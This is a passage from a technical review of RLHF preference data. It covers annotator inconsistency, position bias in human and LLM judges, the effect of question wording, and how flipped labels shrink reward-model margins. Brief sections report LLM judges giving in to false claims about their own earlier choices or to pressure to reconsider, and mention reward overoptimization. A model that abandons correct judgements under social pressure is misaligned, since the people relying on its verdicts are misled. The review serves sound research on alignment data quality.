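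A robustness check raises the same worry. With a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.60 or 1.00. Ghafouri and colleagues call this rate stable, but a measure of self-contradiction should fall as the two items become more similar. The larger pool has about 44,000 pairs at the 0.9 threshold. The pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same message, since comparing the opening answers within each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations would yield up to 48,000 pairs.

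### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. Their gaps range from 15 to 90 points and average 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories, two of which come from older research on surveys and decisions.

The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to Converse's 1964 study of American public opinion, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, though the biographical article *Philip Converse* traces the term to a 1970 essay. The study found that on some issues, people's answers changed so much over two and four years that they looked almost random. Political scientists disputed this reading early on. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* analysed interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and rejected the claim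 that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people can hold an attitude even if their answers vary.

The second is the constructed preference, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995. In his account, people often have no existing ranking, so they build one when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher number on a scale. They respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may not hold in another context.

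The remaining categories are measurement artifacts, where the person misread the item or misunderstood the task, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

| Category | Cases | Example from PRISM | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
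| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that leading an insurrection makes someone a bad person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories by judgement. They classified all 18 repeats with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that the taxonomy captures something real. But the pattern is largely a result of their coding, because one of their questions was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and they answered no for greetings. Someone could also have a view about a greeting, finding it pleasant the first time and tiresome the third. Since all 44 cases had already shown a gap of at least 15 points, we can't use them to estimate how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats, or how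 many consistent ratings are also non-attitudes.

Another problem with treating these cases as changes over time is that, from the second turn onwards, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. Few people would type "Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person" word for word on two occasions, so the ratings of 63 and 85 probably came from a single screen, where someone saw two identical answers and moved the sliders to different places. The difference seems more likely to reflect an imprecise slider, or a feeling that one answer has to win, than an unsettled political view. The greeting is stronger evidence of change over time, because three identical answers from one model must have appeared on at least two screens.

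A gap in scores also doesn't always change a preference label. Someone in a bad mood might rate every answer on a screen 20 points lower than usual without changing their ranking. Kirk and colleagues accept that their slider makes each person's ratings noisier in exchange for recording how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

### One request in two wordings

PluriHarms allows a different test, in which people rate two differently worded versions of what is supposed to be the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of their seven pairs to be equivalent. Across these three, 71% of people's pairs of ratings differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30 points. Differences of more than 30 points made up 5% of the pairs of ratings for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses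 in an app, and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

The average ratings matter more for training. For the app questions, they were 48.2 and 49.3, so individual swings of 30 points or more nearly cancelled out. For the reactor requests, they were 79.6 and 64.7, so people as a group found one version clearly worse. Because the wording is part of a reward model's input, a model trained on judgements like these could learn an unintended form of context dependence, treating some phrasings of a dangerous request more cautiously than others.

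It is debatable whether the two reactor requests are equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, which sounds likely to cause an accident. The second asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a layperson could take for reckless engineering. One researcher made all these judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings to reworded items.

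For the four pairs they expected to differ, they counted a contradiction only when someone rated the milder prompt more than 15 points worse, which happened in 7.9% of cases. One person rated a request for a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. These reversals and the large gaps on equivalent pairs add up to 78 contradictions in 673 observations, or 11.6%, about a third of the original 36%.

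### Errors that share a direction

Contradictions do less damage if they cancel. Take the 60/40 split from earlier, which gives an ideal reward margin of 0.405 in favour of A. Suppose one label in five comes from someone with no preference. If these people toss a coin, A wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 58% of the labels, and the margin shrinks to 0.32. If they all pick B because it is longer, A wins only 48% and the margin becomes −0.08. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of 48% more precise.

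Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms shifts ratings in one direction. They split the raters at the median on a measure of inconsistency and found that the less consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average. If that difference holds, the average over all raters is about 6.6 points below that of the more consistent half, regardless of the number of raters. They also report that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

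Their measure for this part is not the 15-point gap. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes. For each person and theme, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for as many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

A low ratio is supposed to indicate stable preferences, but a careful rater can have a high one, because prompts on one theme can differ a lot in harm and should get different scores. Imagine five prompts about violence, in increasing order of severity, and five harmless prompts that both raters score 0. A strict rater gives the violent prompts 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, for a ratio of about 0.03. A lenient rater gives them 0, 10, 20, 60 and 100, for a ratio of about 1.5. Both rank the violent prompts in the same order and neither has contradicted themselves, yet the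 ratio makes the lenient rater look roughly 50 times less consistent. The link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore be at least partly a result of how the ratio is calculated.

The 18.6% figure has problems too. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on each prompt, with 50 as the cut-off for harm. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published percentage seems to add these two results together, though only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. In addition, Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where the majority verdict of five raters can easily change, so even drawing from a random half of the raters might have changed some verdicts.

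### Inattention, noise models and cost

A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. The PluriHarms pairs give this reply some support, since careless clicking alone would not obviously produce 5% on one pair and 24% on another. But nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, where even someone skimming will rarely go wrong. The reply is weaker for PRISM, because someone with no view about a greeting and someone who drags the slider carelessly produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they can't observe what annotators were thinking.

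Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle the inconsistency, for instance a Bradley-Terry model with extra parameters for each annotator or item. The researchers agree that such models could help, and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but they argue that the categories of inconsistency need different remedies. Developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, and fix the task where it confuses people. This advice is sensible if anyone can tell the categories apart. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict who was inconsistent, so developers cannot use them to screen annotators when hiring. Repeating items also fails to detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because that person's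 answers are consistent.

Cost is a weaker objection. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that these duplicates can measure an annotator's quality more precisely than comparison with an expert's labels, provided that diligent annotators give a repeated item the same label.

### Asking the same person again

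Planned repeats are rare but give a cleaner measurement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. The scale also allowed ties, so some mismatches may not be reversals.

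Leaving ties aside, if someone chooses A with probability $p$ each time, two answers match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. A person who leans 80/20 on every pair would produce this result. So would a person with firm views on 36% of the pairs who tosses a coin on the rest, and two answers per pair cannot distinguish weak preferences from this mixture of genuine preferences and non-attitudes. The design in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) could, because its participants made some of the same choices, about which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

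Repeat agreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. By the same reasoning, the best achievable accuracy on the "much better" labels is 74% if people are fully consistent on some pairs and choose at random on the others, and 85% if they are equally inconsistent on all pairs. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8% on labels of this kind, so it may have little left to learn. Two people with identical tastes who each choose A 80% of the time would agree with each other only 68% of the time, which is below the rate Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT.

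Annotators answer more consistently on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed by more than one point, even though different annotators agreed only modestly on overall similarity. This suggests that the disagreement came from lasting differences between people rather than slips. However, one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so the 15-point rule would have flagged a one-point change as inconsistent. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) guess that people's reliability is at most about 0.9, and point out that the synthetic annotators researchers often use to test personalized reward models are perfectly consistent by construction.

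Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on their filtered ratings, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve one. The nearest evidence comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated annotators with a language model and flipped labels at random to represent their inconsistency. When the reward models learned from unflipped labels, best-of-N kept producing better responses as N grew. With 25% of labels flipped, best-of-N showed overoptimization, where pushing harder for a high score stops improving the responses and can make them worse. The researchers chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that had this effect; 17.5% did not. A person who agrees with themselves 68% of the time corresponds to a flip rate of 20%, which is between those two rates.

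## Presentation order and question wording in comparison tasks

An annotator who gives conflicting answers about the same pair of responses may have seen them in a different order each time, or may have answered a slightly different question. A standard reward model scores one response at a time, and its input includes neither the order nor the question on the annotator's form, so both are hidden context. Only the presentation changes here, unlike in the PluriHarms rewordings, which changed the item that people rated.

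### Does the second response have an advantage?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators rated each response separately, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. Response 2 came out ahead on 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 on 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Slight preferences, where a small influence could most easily change the choice, accounted for 3.7 of those points.

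Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have preferred Response 2 more often because stronger language models wrote more of the second responses, or because annotators favour whatever they read last. In the separate helpfulness ratings, Response 2 also scored higher more often, on 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for Response 1. That is consistent with a real difference in quality, but the same annotators gave those ratings with both responses in front of them, so recency could have affected the ratings too. Showing some of the pairs in reverse order would have distinguished between the two explanations.

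*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages and repeated a tenth of the pairs with the sides flipped. Over 90% of human verdicts stayed the same. The paper concludes that position bias is very low, which is probably right for its pairs. But many of those pairs were easy, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that rank near the bottom in every language. The figure may also overstate how consistent individual annotators are. Elsewhere in the study, a verdict is the majority of three votes. If the same is true here, three people who each choose A 86% of the time would return the same majority verdict on 90% of repeats, but each would match their own earlier answer only 76% of the time. Annotators may also remember a pair and repeat their earlier answer, which is why *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation evaluation, omits human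 order tests.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested crowdworkers on 750 pairs and counted how often they chose the same position in both orders. The rate for the more favored position was 20%, compared with 32% for Vicuna, an early open model. Koo and colleagues conclude that people have this bias too, but less of it. However, ordinary inconsistency could account for the whole human figure. Choosing at random would give about 25%, and a person with no order effect, who chooses response A with probability $p$ regardless of position, would pick the first position in both orders with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 20% when $p$ is 0.72.

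Taken together, these studies suggest a small order effect in people, and they don't rule out none.

### Model judges

Developers also collect preference labels from language models, and estimates of position bias vary widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human labels. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for position A was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. With ties left out, the HelpSteer2 tilt is 0.033 on the same scale, larger than the bias of seven judges and smaller than that of the other fourteen. When the order changed, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs, about the same as the human rate in PARIKSHA, and on 17% of pairs from a harder benchmark.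 So we can no longer assume that model judges are generally more sensitive to order than people.

Reversing the order of two responses can change an LLM judge's verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts after reversal on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The effect also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in the MT-Bench test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. Its verdict changed with the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

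When a judge can't tell which response is better, presentation order seems to decide the verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four model judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict didn't change when the order was swapped. On the pairs whose verdict did change, their verdicts in the original order were right only 47–51% of the time, no better than guessing.

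Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias but also the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, because it made the same mistake consistently. The repeated ratings discussed earlier also do not reveal position bias wherever the order stayed fixed.

### What randomizing sides does

The usual remedy is to put each response on a random side. Suppose A is better than B by a true margin of 0.5, so that without any order effect people would prefer it 62.2% of the time. Now suppose that whichever response comes second gains 0.5. The margin in favour of A is then 1 when A is second and 0 when A is first. With sides assigned at random, the average preference for A is

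$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(0.5+0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(0.5-0.5) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.731 + 0.500) \approx 61.6\%$$

A reward model fitted to these labels learns a margin of ln(0.616/0.384), or about 0.47, which is about 6% smaller than the true margin of 0.5. The ranking doesn't change, even with a larger order effect, because the average stays above one half whenever the true margin is positive. But a larger order effect shrinks the margin more. With an order effect of 2, the model learns a margin of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

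An order effect of 0.5 is realistic for an older model judge. If $b$ is the order effect in favour of the first position and the two choices are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{first position chosen both times})}{P(\text{second position chosen both times})} = e^{2b}$$

whatever the true margin is, because the margin cancels. Koo and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose the first position twice on 17% of pairs and the second position twice on 6%. That gives a $b$ of about 0.52. For the people who labeled HelpSteer2, the corresponding effect would be roughly 0.13 even if order caused the entire tilt. Randomizing sides would then turn a true margin of 0.5 into 0.498.

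*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows the same compression in real choices. Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment in which older language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models, with each pair shown in both orders. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Each of these items gives one win to each side, which pulls the overall share towards one half. If the model-written text wins 80% of the remaining items, for example, its overall share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%.

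All of this depends on the sides being balanced. Suppose responses from one language model, X, appear second 80% of the time, and that they are slightly worse than the alternatives, by a margin of 0.25. With an order effect of 0.5 in favour of the second position, X's responses win

$$0.8\,\sigma(-0.25+0.5) + 0.2\,\sigma(-0.25-0.5) \approx 51.4\%$$

of the comparisons, and the fitted margin favours the worse responses. The reward model never learns that X's responses came second. It does see what they look like, and if X writes longer answers or uses more bullet points, the order effect becomes a reward for length or bullet points, which optimization can then amplify.

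This is why Watts and colleagues had every model appear equally often on each side. It also makes Wang and colleagues' two explanations more of a problem together than either is alone. If stronger models mostly came second and annotators also favoured the second response, the labels would exaggerate the stronger models' real advantage, and training a reward model on those labels would not reveal by how much.

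Presentation order can also affect labels from a model judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that language models labeling pairs with available human choices agreed with those choices 63.0% of the time when the response people had chosen came first and 69.3% when it came second. A developer who always put the same system's output second would get noticeably different training data from one who always put it first.

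### Changing only the question

Annotators also need to know what criterion to use when comparing responses, and they learn it from the question on the form. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox et al., 2025) tested how much that question matters in a simple game where the researchers knew the right answers.

Participants learned to steer a delivery vehicle around a grid, losing points for moving and earning many for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, the researchers could calculate which path a person should prefer under different assumptions about how people turn scores into choices.

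They call each such assumption a preference model. All the models they studied have the logistic form of Bradley-Terry, but each compares a different quantity. The *partial return* model adds up the points earned along the path. The *regret* model measures how far each move fell short of the best available move. The *change-in-expected-return* model adds the points earned to any improvement in the vehicle's prospects, and it makes the same predictions as the regret model unless moves have random results.

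The partial return and regret models can predict opposite preferences. Suppose a vehicle is ten moves from a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per move, so its best possible total is 40. One path heads straight for the goal for three moves and earns −3. Another heads the wrong way for three moves but picks up a coin worth 1 point, and earns −2. The partial return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the detour, because it earns 1 point more. But the detour leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, which lowers the best possible total to −2 + 50 − 13 = 35. The detour therefore has a regret of 5 and the direct path has none, so the regret model predicts that over 99% will prefer the direct path.

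Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's preferences fit a chosen preference model. They showed the quantity the model uses beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

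They also fitted a reward function to each set of labels, worked out the best way to play under that reward, and checked how well it scored under the real rules. The study therefore measures the effect of question wording on behaviour as well as on labels.

| What changed | Target | People (changed / control) | Labels closer to target? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
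| Quantity displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
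| Question, game with random moves | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Question, game with random moves | Regret | 10 / 10 | Unclear, not significant | Mixed |

Changing the question had a small effect on the labels, and only the "immediate outcomes" wording moved them significantly towards its target. In the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to unpredictable places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage labels based on change in expected return, but the question moved people significantly towards regret. So even a carefully worded question can shift labels in a direction its designers did not intend.

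The effect of question wording on labels is better established than its effect on the behaviour learned from them. Under the "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" questions, the fitted rewards led to near-optimal play more often than under the neutral question. But this comparison was read from performance curves without a significance test, and each set of labels came from only nine people. In two rows of the table, the effect on labels also did not match the effect on the learned reward. Training people in partial return moved their labels as intended but made the learned reward worse, while training them in regret before a new game left their labels unchanged but improved the reward.

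Applying this to language models takes some care because most RLHF treats a whole response as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between their preference models largely disappear in that case. The distinction matters more for agents on long tasks. Someone comparing two half-finished attempts to fix a program could reasonably favour the one with more tests passing so far or the one with the sounder plan, and the question "Which is better?" leaves that choice open. For ordinary chat responses, the grid-world results support only the more general point that the question helps determine the criterion. The researchers could also tell which wording produced the more accurate reward because they knew the grid world's true scoring rules, which chat lacks.

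### "Greatest", "best" and "worst"

Reward models themselves can respond unexpectedly to the wording of a prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary (between about 128,000 and 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols) as a possible answer. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

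For "greatest", the scores differed more sharply among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and for "best" in nine. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. A reward model should score answers to these prompts differently, because the prompt is part of its input and "love" is a poor answer to a question about the worst thing ever. More surprisingly, some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both "best" and "worst", so the ranking for one was not simply the reverse of the ranking for the other.

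People choosing between an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and a plainer one with few tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Annotators are normally asked to choose the better response, not the worse one. Drawing on the holiday finding, Christian and colleagues conjecture that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among negative words, which matter for recognizing harmful text.

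If annotators behave like the holidaymakers, "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" would produce contradictory labels for some pairs, even though the answer to one question should determine the answer to the other. This would be worth testing, but Christian and colleagues did not vary the annotators' question. A simpler explanation for their results is that the models may distinguish more finely among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones, whatever the prompt asks for. Unlike a fixed insensitivity to negative words, this would explain why the pattern reversed for "worst" in half of the models.

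### Why more labels don't help

Randomizing sides balances out order effects because they help A on some labels and B on others. It doesn't balance out the effect of question wording when every annotator sees the same question. Suppose annotators would prefer a cautious response by a margin of 0.1, but the wording adds 0.3 in favour of a more confident one. The labels then favour the confident response by 0.2. As in the earlier case of annotators who all picked the longer response, collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

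Developers could vary the question's wording on a sample of pairs to see whether it affects the labels. Averaging across wordings would not produce a neutral answer, however. Averaging across the two presentation orders is meaningful because nobody wants either order to influence the label. But if half the labels came from asking about "better immediate outcomes" and half from asking about "better decision-making", the average would be an unwanted blend of two criteria. Developers have to choose the right question, or include the question in the reward model's input so that the model can learn a separate preference for each.

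Anything else that biases many labels in the same direction causes the same problem. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the annotator's state of mind could do this. They hypothesize that people under prolonged strain, for instance while reading distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, so the average preference rises by 3 points. If it started at 50%, it becomes 53%, a margin of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. That is less than a third of the margin from a 60/40 split, but under the drift penalty with $\beta$ at 0.1, it multiplies the ideal policy's odds of giving the comforting response by about 3.3.

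The shift remains even if each annotator is affected independently. Shared working conditions also make labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

These numbers are assumptions, and the paper presents no data on annotators. The evidence for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and it is unknown whether people who compare chatbot responses experience similar strain or whether it changes their choices. The proposed audit would test whether preferences drift over a working session or after a run of distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The audit would need timestamps and, ideally, annotator identities, which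 public preference datasets often leave out.

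## Swapped choices and flipped labels: how much error a reward model absorbs

Carelessness and question wording can change what an annotator chooses. A label can also record B when the annotator chose A. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone else reverses their choice, and how many reversed labels a reward model can absorb.

### Defending a choice one did not make

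Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option you chose for one you rejected. In the original experiment, which Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu repeated this with 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. On half the trials, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants didn't object in 182 of these 200 trials (91%). One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

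Participants' written justifications suggest less gullibility than the 91% figure does. The justification drew on the swapped response in only 21% of the swapped trials. In 34.5%, it described the response the person had actually chosen, so some participants probably remembered their choice and barely read the page. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match to either response.

The swap also came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation platform would already have stored the correct label. The study therefore shows people defending choices they did not make, but it does not measure how often labels are wrong. It suggests that asking annotators to explain their answers is a poor way to catch recording errors. Wu describes one such error in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, where a scoring bug had affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found it months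 after release by inspecting the data.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Each model chose a response and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the first answer contained only the choice, with no explanation to refer back to, acceptance rose significantly in four models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1 (from 1.5% to 51.7%). The median model gave in far more often, 91.4% of the time, when Wu described its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider. Neither problem arises if a developer asks a judge only once, in a fresh conversation.

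### What random flips do to a margin

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers A, and some error then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the label says. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If 80% prefer A and 20% of labels flip, $q$ is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The ideal Bradley-Terry margin falls from ln 4, about 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), about 0.75. Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives:

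$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Random flips move every split towards 50/50, but most labels still favor A as long as fewer than half are flipped. At exactly half, the labels contain no information about anyone's preferences.

| Labels flipped | Margin, 60/40 pair | Margin, 80/20 pair | Margin, 99/1 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.05 | 2.11 |
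| 20% | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Large margins shrink fastest, because a few contrary labels are enough to rule out near-unanimity. The flip rate that halves a margin is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{half}} = \frac{s}{(1+s)^2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

which is 22% for an 80/20 pair and 8% for a 99/1 pair. It never exceeds 25%, the limit for pairs that are almost evenly split.

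### Smaller margins, steady accuracy

Wu tested the effect of this kind of noise in real training runs with two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion). Wu trained both on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels flipped, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. According to a curve fitted to the results, the average margin halved when 16.3% of the training labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

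By the formula above, DeBERTa's figure corresponds to pairs that split about 94 to 6. That is much more lopsided than the known agreement rates for HH-RLHF suggest, so the clean model's margins were probably already too large. Gemma's figure is above the 25% ceiling, so something other than the label shares was keeping its margins up. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but the two models also differed in architecture and learning rate. Wu also made no measurements between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

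DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and it dropped to chance only at 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and in theory random flips don't change that.

The small losses that did occur look like the effect of having less data. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show that a method designed for noisy labels needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to match training on clean ones, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction flipped. At 30% flips that is 6.25 times as many, so Wu's 160,800 labels would be equivalent to about 26,000 clean ones. By this rough guide, DeBERTa's three losses come to 1.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points for each halving of the effective dataset. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* estimated a fairly similar gain of 1.1 points from each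 doubling of its own dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless verdict, followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels. The fit was looser, however, and the paper suggests that noisy labels may need more comparisons.

In an earlier experiment on four datasets, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, concluded that flipped labels do not affect reward models until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong. That threshold is too high for some of their models. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Llama-2-7B kept the least, on HH-RLHF. If its peak accuracy was around 70%, it fell to about 55%, which is close to guessing. Models with 350 million and one billion parameters kept 89% and 90% on the same dataset, so size does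 not reliably protect against noise. The chat version of Llama-2-7B kept 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities drifted towards 50% as noise increased. On UltraFeedback, this happened to improve calibration, because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident. With 30% of labels flipped, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

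Halving a margin therefore does less harm than it might seem. Best-of-N picks the same response when every margin shrinks by the same factor. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as before, even a margin of 0.75 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of A over B by about 1,900.

Changes in the order matter more, and accuracy doesn't reflect all of them. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels with a new random seed would presumably change the order of some pairs too, so the flips may not have caused all of the changes.

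### Clear pairs and close pairs

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, so Wu flipped 30% of labels on either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the order of 40% of test pairs. Flipping the largest-margin pairs changed the order of 23%, little more than the 20% changed by random flips at the same rate. Wu concludes that errors do the most damage on ambiguous pairs, where annotators are most likely to make them.

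The Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite, that reversing labels has a larger effect on clear preferences than on close ones. If a pair splits 52/48, reversing all its labels moves the ideal margin only from 0.08 to −0.08. Reversing a 95/5 pair moves it from 2.94 to −2.94, and a network that shares its parameters across pairs should carry that error over to many others.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, found the predicted pattern in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward. They flipped the labels of the clearest pairs and trained a policy on the resulting reward model. For one robot, flipping 6.25% of the labels left the policy with 94% of the reward that training on the true reward would achieve, and flipping 25% left it with 9%.

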